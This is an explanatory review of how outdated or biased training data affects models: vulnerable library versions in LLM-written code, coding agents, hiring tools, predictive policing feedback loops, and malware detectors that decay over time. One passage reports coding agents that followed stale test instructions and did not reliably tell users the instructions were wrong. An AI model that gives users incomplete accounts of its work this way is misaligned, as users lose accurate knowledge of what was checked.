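An outdated library can be a security risk even if the program works. When someone discovers a flaw that attackers could use, the developers usually fix it in a new version, and public databases list the versions affected. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked which versions ten models choose. They gave the models 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and asked them to note a version beside each library.

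Depending on the model, 36.7–55.7% of the answers included at least one library version with a known flaw, and 63–75% of the vulnerable versions had flaws rated high or critical. Between 72% and 91% of each model's flaws had been public before its training cutoff. The models also tended to choose the same versions. The library Requests has had more than 50 releases, but 75% of the answers that specified a version of it used 2.31.0.

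The median version was already 9 to 31 months old at the model's training cutoff, depending on the model. Both ends of that range rely on cutoff dates that Wang and colleagues got by asking the models, and van Adrichem and colleagues showed that a model's direct answer about the date can be unreliable. For GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is published, the figure was about 16 months.

The library versions DeepSeek-V3.2 chose also worked better with an older version of Python. In one set of programs, 91% installed and passed a basic check under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12, which came out in 2023. Python 3.12 no longer includes a component that many older library versions need for installation.

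However, the security figures overstate the effect of models choosing outdated versions. When a model named no version, Wang and colleagues assumed the latest release as of February 2026, and some of those releases also had known flaws. Django 6.0.1, the most common vulnerable version, came out after most of the models' training cutoffs, so it was probably the researchers' assumption rather than the models' choice.

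When GPT-5.4 noted versions beside the libraries, 46.2% of its answers included a known flaw. When asked for a separate requirements file, it named a version for only 6.45% of the libraries, and nearly all the others counted as the latest release, but 28.1% of the answers still included a known flaw. As a rough estimate, outdated choices may therefore explain only about 18 of the 46.2 percentage points.

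Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies. The table shows the share of answers with at least one known flaw.

| Model | No remedy | Told to avoid known flaws | Given suitable versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.7% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% |

A general instruction hardly helped, while a list of versions chosen from current databases removed most of the risk. Some risk remained because every version of a few libraries had a known flaw and because the models added libraries that were not on the list.

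### Coding agents with tools

In all these tests, the models worked without tools. Many programmers now use coding agents, in which a language model can also search files, look things up online, run programs and correct its own mistakes. If an agent calls a function that no longer exists, it will get an error message and can try again.

There is good evidence that models write better code for a particular library version when they can look up documentation or see the error from a failed test. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 problems that each required a particular version. The best models of the time solved 48–51% without help. Retrieving documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5%, and letting it see the error from one test and try again raised the rate to 63.4%. A second attempt after seeing the error raised GPT-4.1-mini's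 rate from 44.2% to 68.0%.

Cipollone and colleagues object that an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge. An old call that still works produces no error, so nothing prompts the agent to check it. In one of Misra and colleagues' problems, GPT-4o mini drew a chart using a deprecated parameter, `bw`, and failed because the test checked for that parameter. Its code might have passed a test that checked only whether a chart appeared.

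Cipollone and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch items, and it never used the tool. The model was completing a single call and had been instructed to output only the missing code, so this is weak evidence about how an agent would behave on a whole project. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) reports that the amount of checking depends heavily on the instructions and the model's effort setting. With the least specific instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna did not open the library's files in 23.7% of runs, but it almost always opened them when the instructions were more specific. It read the library's source code in 23% of runs at low effort, compared with 81% at high effort.

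The most direct evidence on current agents is about the library versions they choose, not the calls they write. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a library or a version. Among the runs that used the expected library, Opus chose a version other than the latest in 29% and DeepSeek in 39%.

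These averages combine very different results. Neither agent chose an outdated version of a Python or JavaScript library, which agents usually install with a command that finds the latest version. GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other routine jobs, has no such command, and both agents wrote an outdated version in all 30 runs. For one common component, they wrote version 4 when the latest was 7.0.1. Without the GitHub Actions tasks, the averages fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

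Looking up the version did not always solve the problem. DeepSeek twice consulted an index that was itself out of date. In another run, it found that the latest version of a database library was 26.7.0 but still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Some older choices were sensible because the newest version would not have worked with the rest of the project. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how many of the older versions had security flaws.

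The problem seems to be less frequent when agents work on real projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of a sample of 26,760 code changes proposed by agents added a new library. Three quarters of those stated a version, though not necessarily a current one. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to projects' lists of libraries, some by agents and some by people. Agents chose a version with an already known flaw in 2.46% of cases, far below the rates that Wang and colleagues found for models without tools. But the agents' changes made security slightly worse overall (a net score of −98), while people's changes improved it (+1,316). Tests of whether the program works would not have revealed this, and malware detectors also make errors that ordinary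 tests miss.

Instructions for running tests can also be out of date. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), a project's instructions told agents to run tests in a folder that no longer existed. The command ran no tests, but because of the way the agents called it, the system reported success. The agents nearly always fixed the assigned bug, and in 130 of the 133 cases where they followed outdated instructions, they later found the right tests or folder. However, they did not reliably tell the user that the instructions were wrong.

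Automatic checks can catch outdated versions without relying on the model. Sharma and colleagues' program, YUL, compares every version an agent tries to add with the latest release, blocks outdated ones and names the current version. With YUL, Opus ended up with the latest release in 39 of 42 cases and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. YUL would need exceptions for projects that have good reason to stay on an old version, and it doesn't check whether the code uses outdated calls.

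For library calls, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (*Beyond Repository Boundaries*, 2026) propose giving the model relevant parts of the library's source code, from the exact version the project uses. They tested this on 316 tasks, each with older and newer library versions, and report that it worked better than retrieving the official documentation. It also suits projects that stay on an old version, because the model is given the functions that version contains.

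## Hiring and policing: records produced by earlier decisions

Employers and police forces often get no warning of errors in their records, because their own decisions determine which new records they receive. An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, and police discover crime mostly where they patrol. New data may therefore repeat an old error instead of correcting it.

### Outcomes that no one records

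In the profession example, 2,000 new records arrived every year whatever the model predicted, so the estimate slowly approached the truth. By contrast, a hiring algorithm gets feedback only on the people the employer hires, as Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

Suppose a firm's model predicts an applicant's chance of doing well from their college alone, and the firm hires applicants with a predicted chance of at least 50%. Of 100 past hires from one college, 40 did well, so the model predicts 40%. The college has since improved, and 60% of its graduates would now do well. But the firm rejects them all, so it gets no new records of how they perform, and the model keeps predicting 40% however often the firm retrains it. A sliding window, which keeps only recent records, would eventually discard the 100 old ones and leave the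 model with no records from that college.

An overestimate doesn't last as long. If the model predicted 60% and the true rate had fallen to 40%, the firm would keep hiring from the college, notice the failures and lower its estimate.

The firm could test its low estimate by hiring a few graduates against the model's advice. With five such hires a year, the pooled estimate would take 20 years to reach 50%, because the firm would need 100 new records at 60% to balance 100 old ones at 40%. Using only the new hires would be faster, but after five years the firm would have just 25 of them, and the estimate would typically be off by about ten points.

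Some screening tools learn from earlier hiring decisions instead of job performance. Their data includes rejected applicants, but it shows only what recruiters decided, not how well those applicants would have done the job. If recruiters unfairly rejected members of a group, the model learns to treat those rejections as correct.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon began building software to rate job applicants in 2014. Dastin (2018) described the project in a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms that appeared in past candidates' résumés. The software gave applicants one to five stars.

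Amazon's hiring models learned from résumés submitted to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the models were not rating men and women equally for software jobs and other technical posts. The models lowered the scores of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

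Amazon edited the programs to ignore the particular terms it had found, but this couldn't guarantee that the programs wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The system also often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but had not relied on them alone.

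The explanation for the penalty depends on what the models were trained to predict, which the report does not specify. A shortage of women among past applicants doesn't by itself create a penalty. If 1,000 men and 100 women had applied and the company had hired 10% of each group, the word "women's" would not have helped predict who was hired. A penalty could arise if recruiters had hired a smaller share of the women, or if the models gave higher scores to résumés that resembled those of past applicants, which rarely contained the word. It could also have arisen partly by chance, since some of the 50,000 terms must have been rare.

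It is also unclear whether the age of the résumés caused the tool's bias toward men. This would be historical-data bias only if women's position had improved during or after those ten years, and Dastin gives no figures on that. When the article appeared, men still far outnumbered women in technical jobs at other large technology companies, and Amazon did not publish its own figures. The tool's preference may therefore have matched the current workforce as well as the past one. The case is good evidence that a model can learn from a company's records to discriminate, but it does little to show that newer records would have prevented this.

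### Language models as recruiters

Recent audits test general-purpose language models instead of tools trained on one company's files. Researchers give a model the same résumé under different names and compare its decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way, using 6,007 real American job advertisements. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a telephone interview. Half the names were typical of Black Americans and half of white Americans.

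GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave different answers to the two names in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The white name succeeded in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. Human employers have shown similar gaps in experiments with fictitious applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a gap of about 3.2 points in Boston and Chicago in 2004, and Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points at 108 large companies in 2022. GPT-3.5's gap falls between these two figures, as one would expect from a model that pools data from both periods. But the experiments involved different employers and jobs, so this could be a coincidence.

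The 13 models released since 2024 match neither figure. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, because the later models presumably also learned from decades of older text. However, the researchers did not compare models before and after post-training. Their evidence for the earlier pattern comes only from GPT-3.5, and tests disagree about that model's gender bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes the JobFair evaluation, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry covered. The paper also cites a comparison by Rozado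 in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions.

The wording of the task may explain some of the disagreement. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), models had to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for each of 332,044 Indian job advertisements. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time and Gemma 87.3%. A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a nearly constant answer, as in the profession example, so these figures don't show how strongly either model preferred one sex. The age of web text is unlikely to explain the results, because no single year's hiring pattern could match both models.

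A model can also favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models on 120 real résumés, varying the names or pronouns. The models were 14.5% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as better qualified. But most of the models recommended lower pay for women. Averaged across industries, the largest pay gap for any model was under 3 cents per dollar, compared with a 16-cent gap between American men and women working full time in 2024.

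The gap in recommended pay ran in the same direction as the real gap but was smaller. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the national one includes differences in occupation and experience, which the identical résumés removed. So a small gap between identical applicants could still reflect old pay patterns.

None of these audits measures what happens to real applicants. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a test of a recruitment model on 572 English CVs, states this limitation. Evidence about real decisions may come from the courts. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

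### Beyond the figures of any year

If a model is merely outdated, its output should resemble some earlier year. If the output is more extreme than the figures for any year, the model has a different problem, which newer records of the same kind might not fix.

In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten language models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of these occupations, while men did so in only five. All ten models included fewer men, on average, than current American labour figures would suggest. Women's share of many occupations used to be lower, so the gap would be larger if the stories were compared with older figures.

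Image generators erred in the other direction. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared generated pictures of 20 occupations with American labour figures. The table gives some results, including the worst model for hair stylists, social workers and teachers.

| Occupation | Women in the workforce | Women in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Hair stylist | 92% | 31% |
| Social worker | 82% | 22% |
| Teacher | 74% | 17% |
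| Scientist | 48% | 1–18%, depending on the model |
| Cleaner | 46% | 8–20%, depending on the model |

The figures for scientists might match the workforce of several decades ago, but those for teachers and social workers can't, because women have held most of these jobs in the United States for generations. A model that makes men the default for nearly every occupation would produce both results, even if it hadn't learned any year's workforce accurately.

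Many audits use labour figures for only one year, so they can't show whether a model's output is outdated or exaggerates current gaps. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), for example, compares the language model OLMo 3 with the figures for 2025. Adding figures for earlier years would show whether the model's output resembled the past.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared online media with several years of census data in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, published in *Nature*. Women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although census data showed no clear age difference in the workforce since 2009. For sales, management and natural resources, the age gap in Google's images was larger than in any census year they examined. In sales, women were older than men in all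 those years. The images therefore did not match the present or recent workforce, though they might have matched a workforce from before 2009 better.

Guilbeault and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. The model then scored these résumés and others from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, especially among men, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

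These differences could affect a ranking, but the average penalty is small. With occupation and name held constant, each year of age added 0.04 points to the score, so being 1.6 years younger would lower a woman's score by less than a tenth of a point. For men, each year added another 0.04 points, or an extra 1.2 points over 30 years. Unlike the résumés of Gao and colleagues, these résumés also differed in experience, so a higher score for an older applicant was not necessarily unfair.

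In a separate experiment with 459 people, those who found a picture of a woman in an occupation estimated the average age of people in that occupation as 5.5 years lower than those who found a picture of a man. If employers' expectations change in the same way, distorted output could influence whom they hire and, through those decisions, later records.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Police records are even more dependent on earlier decisions, because a crime that no one reports or discovers leaves no record. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined how this affected PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur. Its published algorithm treats crimes rather like earthquakes, which raise the risk of aftershocks nearby. The predicted rate in an area at time t is

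λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

where μ is the area's usual rate, t_i is the time of each earlier recorded crime, θ determines how much that crime adds and ω how quickly its effect fades. The formula contains nothing about race or income, but it also can't distinguish an area with little crime from one with few patrols.

Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's drug arrests in 2010 with estimates of drug use from a national health survey, adjusted for the city's population. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, while estimated drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

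They next assumed that police would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm then predicted, with increasing confidence, that most crime would be in the areas where it had already sent police.

The size of this effect depends on the assumed 20%. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions that PredPol had given to police. The survey estimates count drug users, whereas some arrests may have been for selling drugs. PredPol objected that it doesn't predict drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced", as reported in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that the Oakland data came from the police department's crime reports. This may make little difference for drug crimes, which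 seldom have a victim who calls the police.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues used an urn of coloured balls to explain the loop mathematically. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. A single officer draws a ball at random each day, patrols the matching district and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

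Suppose both districts have the same true crime rate, but 70 of the 100 recorded crimes are from A because police used to patrol it more. The officer now goes to A on 70% of days, so the next recorded crime has a 70% chance of being from A. More generally, if A has a share x of n records, its expected share after the next record is

(nx + x) / (n + 1) = x

When patrols follow the records, the expected split stays at 70 to 30 indefinitely. If patrols were divided equally, new records would be split 50–50, and A's share would fall to 60% after 100 more records and 52% after 900.

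This holds for the average over many runs. In any one run, chance variation in the early records can move the split, which eventually settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 70 and 30. That value is usually between 60% and 80%, and practically never as low as the correct 50%.

If the true crime rates differ, the split does not settle at the right value. Write c_A and c_B for the chances of discovering a crime on a visit to A and B. The probability that the next record comes from A is

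p = x c_A / (x c_A + (1 − x) c_B)

and the difference between this and A's present share is

p − x = x(1 − x)(c_A − c_B) / (x c_A + (1 − x) c_B)

If c_A is higher, the difference is positive for every x between 0 and 1, so A's share tends to keep rising until A has nearly all the records and patrols. Suppose the rates are 11% in A and 10% in B. An officer assigned in proportion to crime would go to A on 52.4% of days, but in the urn model A eventually gets almost 100% of the patrols, even if B starts with more records.

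"Eventually" can mean an extremely long time. Starting from 50 records each, with these rates and average luck, A would have only about 61% of the records when the total reached 12,900. Reaching 90% would take more than a trillion records. Each new record changes the shares less as the total grows, so a small difference in crime rates can't quickly shift the balance of a large archive.

Forgetting old records speeds up the process, because the urn stops filling and new balls keep their influence. Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of drug use in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. They began with 609 balls for the first district and 379 for the second, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the first district, although it had only an estimated 56.7% of the crime.

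Forgetting also makes the outcome less stable when crime rates are equal. Chance eventually removes all the balls of one colour, and the other district then receives every patrol. A district that starts with 70% of the balls ends up with every patrol in 70% of runs, so the average split across runs is still 70 to 30. Sliding windows and decaying weights, which can help with old student records, therefore make this problem worse.

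### Discounting what patrols discover

Ensign and colleagues' correction is to discard some discoveries from the district that police visit more. Whenever the officer discovers a crime, they draw a second ball and add the new record only if that ball belongs to the other district. With a 70–30 split, they keep 30% of the discoveries in A and 70% of those in B. The chance of adding a record is then

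for A: x × c_A × (1 − x)

for B: (1 − x) × c_B × x

The factors involving x are the same for both districts, so new records arrive in the ratio c_A to c_B, whatever the old split was. If the true rates are equal, A and B gain records equally fast and the original imbalance fades. A similar method from survey statistics keeps every discovery but weights it by the inverse of the chance that police would visit the district where it was made.

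The correction also worked in simulations with PredPol's algorithm, trained each day on the previous 180 days. The predictions were noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. Some noise is unavoidable because the method discards so much data. If crime rates are equal, it uses 42% of discoveries at a 70–30 split and only 2% at 99–1. If police never visit a district, there is no data to correct, just as an employer can't reweight the records of applicants it never hires.

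Crimes that residents report need no such discount if people in both districts are equally likely to report crime. These reports can weaken the loop even without the correction. If discoveries and reports count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. But willingness to report crime can vary with trust in the police, and officers may not discover crime at its true rate in every area. The correction accounts for how often police visit a district, but not for whom they stop and search there.

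### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's reply, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), centres on PredPol's use of reported crimes. They analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas. Either the algorithm or a human analyst chose the areas, depending on a random assignment, and the officers did not know which had chosen them. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which are usually reported by victims.

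The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the target areas and days when analysts did (p = 0.70). Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Within the target areas, however, arrests were about twice as high on those days, which Brantingham and colleagues attribute to higher crime in the areas the algorithm chose. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third, Foothill, at 8.5% in the algorithm's areas compared with 14.9% in the analysts' areas.

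The trial is evidence that the algorithm did not noticeably change the ethnic mix of arrests. It does not show that the arrests were fair, because the analysts' choices could have been equally biased. It also did not count stops and searches that led to no arrest. Brantingham and Mohler disclose in the published version that they are co-founders and directors of PredPol.

Another limitation is that the trial switched daily between the algorithm and the analysts within the same division. If extra patrols on one day had produced extra records, both could have used those records the next day, so any cumulative feedback would have affected both sides of the comparison. The trial is therefore a better test of one day's choices than of a loop that develops over months.

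It also doesn't contradict the Oakland simulation, which used crimes that police often discover themselves. Brantingham and colleagues accept that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that police can choose whether to pursue. For example, if the doubled arrests in the algorithm's target areas had become training data, those areas would have looked much more crime-ridden in the next prediction, whatever the reason for the increase.

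### Models that learn from text by models

The same loop can occur in text when language models learn from pages that earlier models wrote. Suppose 70 of 100 pages give an old version of a fact and 30 give the new one. If a model writes 100 more pages in the same proportions, the old version's share stays at 70%. If the model always gives the more common version, that share rises to 85%. If people write the 100 pages instead and all give the new version, the old version's share falls to 35%.

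In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that a similar loop affects people's beliefs. A model learns what its users believe and repeats it to them, which makes them more confident, and the next model learns from those more confident users. "Lock-in" means that a belief becomes dominant and hard to change, even if it is false.

Their mathematical version has N − 1 people and one AI model, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes new observations but also listens to the model, which combines everyone's beliefs. Write t_m for how much the model trusts each person and t_p for how much each person trusts the model, where 1 means full trust. Neither side allows for the fact that the other's belief already includes its own. Every round trip therefore multiplies the weight of the old evidence by

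(N − 1) × t_m × t_p

If this product is above 1, the old evidence gains weight exponentially while new observations arrive at a steady rate, so early errors persist and the group's estimate does not converge on the truth. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 on both sides, the product is 4, and five round trips multiply the weight of the first belief by about 1,000. If trust is 0.05 on both sides, the product is 0.25 and the effect shrinks with each round trip. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so a large group doesn't guarantee lock-in.

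They also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-nano. The simulated people discussed four disputed subjects, such as population decline, with an "authority" that had access to all their opinions. On every subject, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But one model played all the roles, and the simulated people believed the authority was an expert and received no outside evidence. Real users can check facts elsewhere and talk to one another.

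The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 ChatGPT conversations over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety decreased over time among GPT-4 users but increased among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety declined after version changes, but only two declines were statistically significant.

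These results only weakly support the hypothesis. Other things may have changed around the same dates, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why variety fell. They also assume that each new version had learned from recent human data, but they couldn't inspect its training data. Messages can also become less varied without becoming more outdated or less accurate, as when people accept a correction. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. To test for lock-in, such an experiment would also need to present new evidence and measure whether people still changed their minds.

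## Malware detectors: why ordinary tests miss the error

Suresh and Guttag's imaginary lender kept 300 of its 1,000 past cases for a final test. Developers usually pick test cases at random from the whole collection, which is called a random split. The test then has the same mix of old and recent cases as the training data, so a model that reproduces the past can do well on it.

Suppose 90% of the records are old and 10% are recent, and the relation between inputs and outcome has reversed in between. A model that follows the old rule is right on 90% of the old cases and 10% of the recent ones. On a random split, its accuracy is

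0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%

The detector's accuracy is 10% on a time split, where every test record is later than all the training records. This is the relevant figure for anyone who will use the detector from now on.

A random split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. A model that follows the new rule is right on 10% of the old cases and 90% of the recent ones, so its accuracy on the random split is 18%. A developer who compared the two models on that split would pick the one that follows the old rule.

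### TESSERACT

Researchers who build malware detectors, programs that recognise harmful software, often reported results from random splits. Some published scores for Android apps were as high as 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested whether such detectors would do as well on apps that appeared after their training data.

The researchers used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many antivirus programs. An app counted as harmless if no program flagged it and as malware if at least four did. The researchers left out apps flagged by one to three programs. They scored detectors by F1, calculated for malware alone.

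On random splits, the malware detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts some members of a family in the training data and others in the test data, so the detector has already seen relatives of the malware it has to find, but in real use new families keep appearing.

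Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malware and the harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector can separate them by signs of age, such as functions that only newer versions of Android offer.
3. The share of malware in the test must match real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

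Breaking the third rule can hide the decay. With 90% malware in both the training and the test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on random splits and 0.96 on the time split. But a program that labelled every app as malware would score 0.95 on such a test.

They also introduced a measure of decay, the "area under time" or AUT. It divides the test period into N slots, usually months, and averages the score across them:

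AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(x_k) + f(x_(k+1))] / 2

where f(x_k) is the score in slot k and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Monthly scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. Scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 also give 0.6, so AUT measures how good a detector was over the period but not whether it was getting worse.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. DREBIN and DeepDrebin, a neural network using the same features, scored 0.85 and 0.84 on random splits. When they were trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on the next four years, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. DREBIN's scores for those four years were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. The earlier study had found the neural network more robust over two years, but this advantage disappeared over four.

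This decay probably came mostly from a lack of newer records, not from the old ones. Kan and colleagues also retrained DREBIN every month on all the apps available so far, and its AUT rose to 0.79, not far below its random-split score, although the old apps were still in the training data. A language model has the same problem when it is asked about events after its training cutoff. A random split hides both this problem and historical-data bias in the strict sense.

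Decay isn't always this steep. Kan and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.80 for Windows programs over 21 months and 0.97 for PDF files over ten weeks. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of an established Windows detector fell only from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months.

### Larger collections and newer detectors

TESSERACT's data ended in 2018, but later studies of Android apps span much longer periods. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers over a million apps from 2013 to 2025. One detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 had an F1 of 0.97 on held-out months from those years, 0.59 on 2016–2017 and 0.47 on 2018–2025, with a partial recovery from 2019 to 2022. In *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the same type of detector, trained on 2013 alone, had an F1 of 0.92 on 2014, 0.40 on 2016–2017 and 0.36 on 2018–2025.

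Nearly all the new errors in LAMDA were missed malware. The detector missed about 2% of malware in the first test and 64% in the last, while false alarms on harmless apps fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps changed less over time. But Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had changed more than malware in their own collection. Perhaps the detector had learned what malware looked like in 2013 and 2014 and classified anything unfamiliar as harmless. Users would notice nothing unusual, because a detector gives no warning when it misses malware.

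Detectors built on language models appear to hold up better. In *Moirae* (2026), a group of language-model agents stayed roughly 87–92% accurate on apps from each year from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011–2016 fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026) reports a similar advantage for another language-model detector. However, a recent language model may have learned from text about the malware of those years, which would break TESSERACT's first rule. A fair comparison would need apps that appeared after the language model's training cutoff.

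### What a time split can still get wrong

Time splits are now accepted practice in security research. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) requires one for any claim about future performance, and *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a benchmark that ranks detectors by AUT. But in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues found that two collections could both follow the rules, cover the same years and still give very different results. All five detectors they tested scored higher on the APIGraph collection than on the Transcendent collection.

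One reason is that results depend on which year the split falls in, an effect Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". The table shows the AUT of two detectors on Transcendent.

| Training year | Test year | DREBIN | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2015 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2015 | 2016 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2016 | 2017 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A researcher who used only the last split would conclude that MalScan was the better detector.

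The source of the apps matters too. In APIGraph, the harmless apps came from Google Play and most of the malware from another source. Chow and colleagues built an extreme version, taking harmless apps from one group of markets and malware from another. The detector HCC had an F1 of 0.94 when the test data kept the same sources and 0.08 when they swapped the sources. It had learned to recognise the market, and a time split alone would not have revealed this.

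Dates can also be wrong. Many collections use the date stored in an app's code, but attackers can change it, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Even a correct creation date can mislead, because old malware returns. Companies told the researchers that they still see some of it years after it first appeared. A test that files such an app under its original year leaves it out of the later period when it is still attacking phones. The return of old malware is also a reason to keep it in the training data.

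Chow and colleagues surveyed the collections that other researchers use and found that 95% broke at least three of their recommendations.

### Rare changes and old labels

Even a test on recent cases can miss an outdated rule if few of the cases have changed. Of the 16,501 Cochrane questions that Vladika and colleagues collected, 512 had a changed verdict. A model that got all 512 wrong would lose about three percentage points of accuracy on the full set, which is small enough to be mistaken for ordinary error.

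Test labels can also be out of date. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize. In a test on last month's apps, some new malware would probably still be labeled "harmless", and a detector that missed it would be marked correct. Similarly, if an employer tests a screening tool against its recruiters' past decisions, the tool scores well by repeating their mistakes.

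Leaving out doubtful cases can make a test easier. In the original APIGraph dataset, an app counted as malware only if at least 15 antivirus programs had flagged it. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with lower thresholds and tested HCC on the last 18 months of data. Its AUT was 0.84 on the original, 0.79 with a threshold of four and 0.68 with a threshold of two. Apps that few antivirus programs recognise were evidently harder for HCC too. On Transcendent, changing the threshold had no clear effect.

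People who check a model's output by hand may not notice the error either. An outdated answer was once correct, so it looks more plausible than a random mistake and may agree with what the reviewer learned years ago. An old library call can even run without an error. Reviewers also see only what the system displays, so they never see a new pair of products that Apriori has discarded.

### Monitoring a model in use

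Companies often monitor models after release, but there is little evidence of how well this works. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate monitoring in live use.

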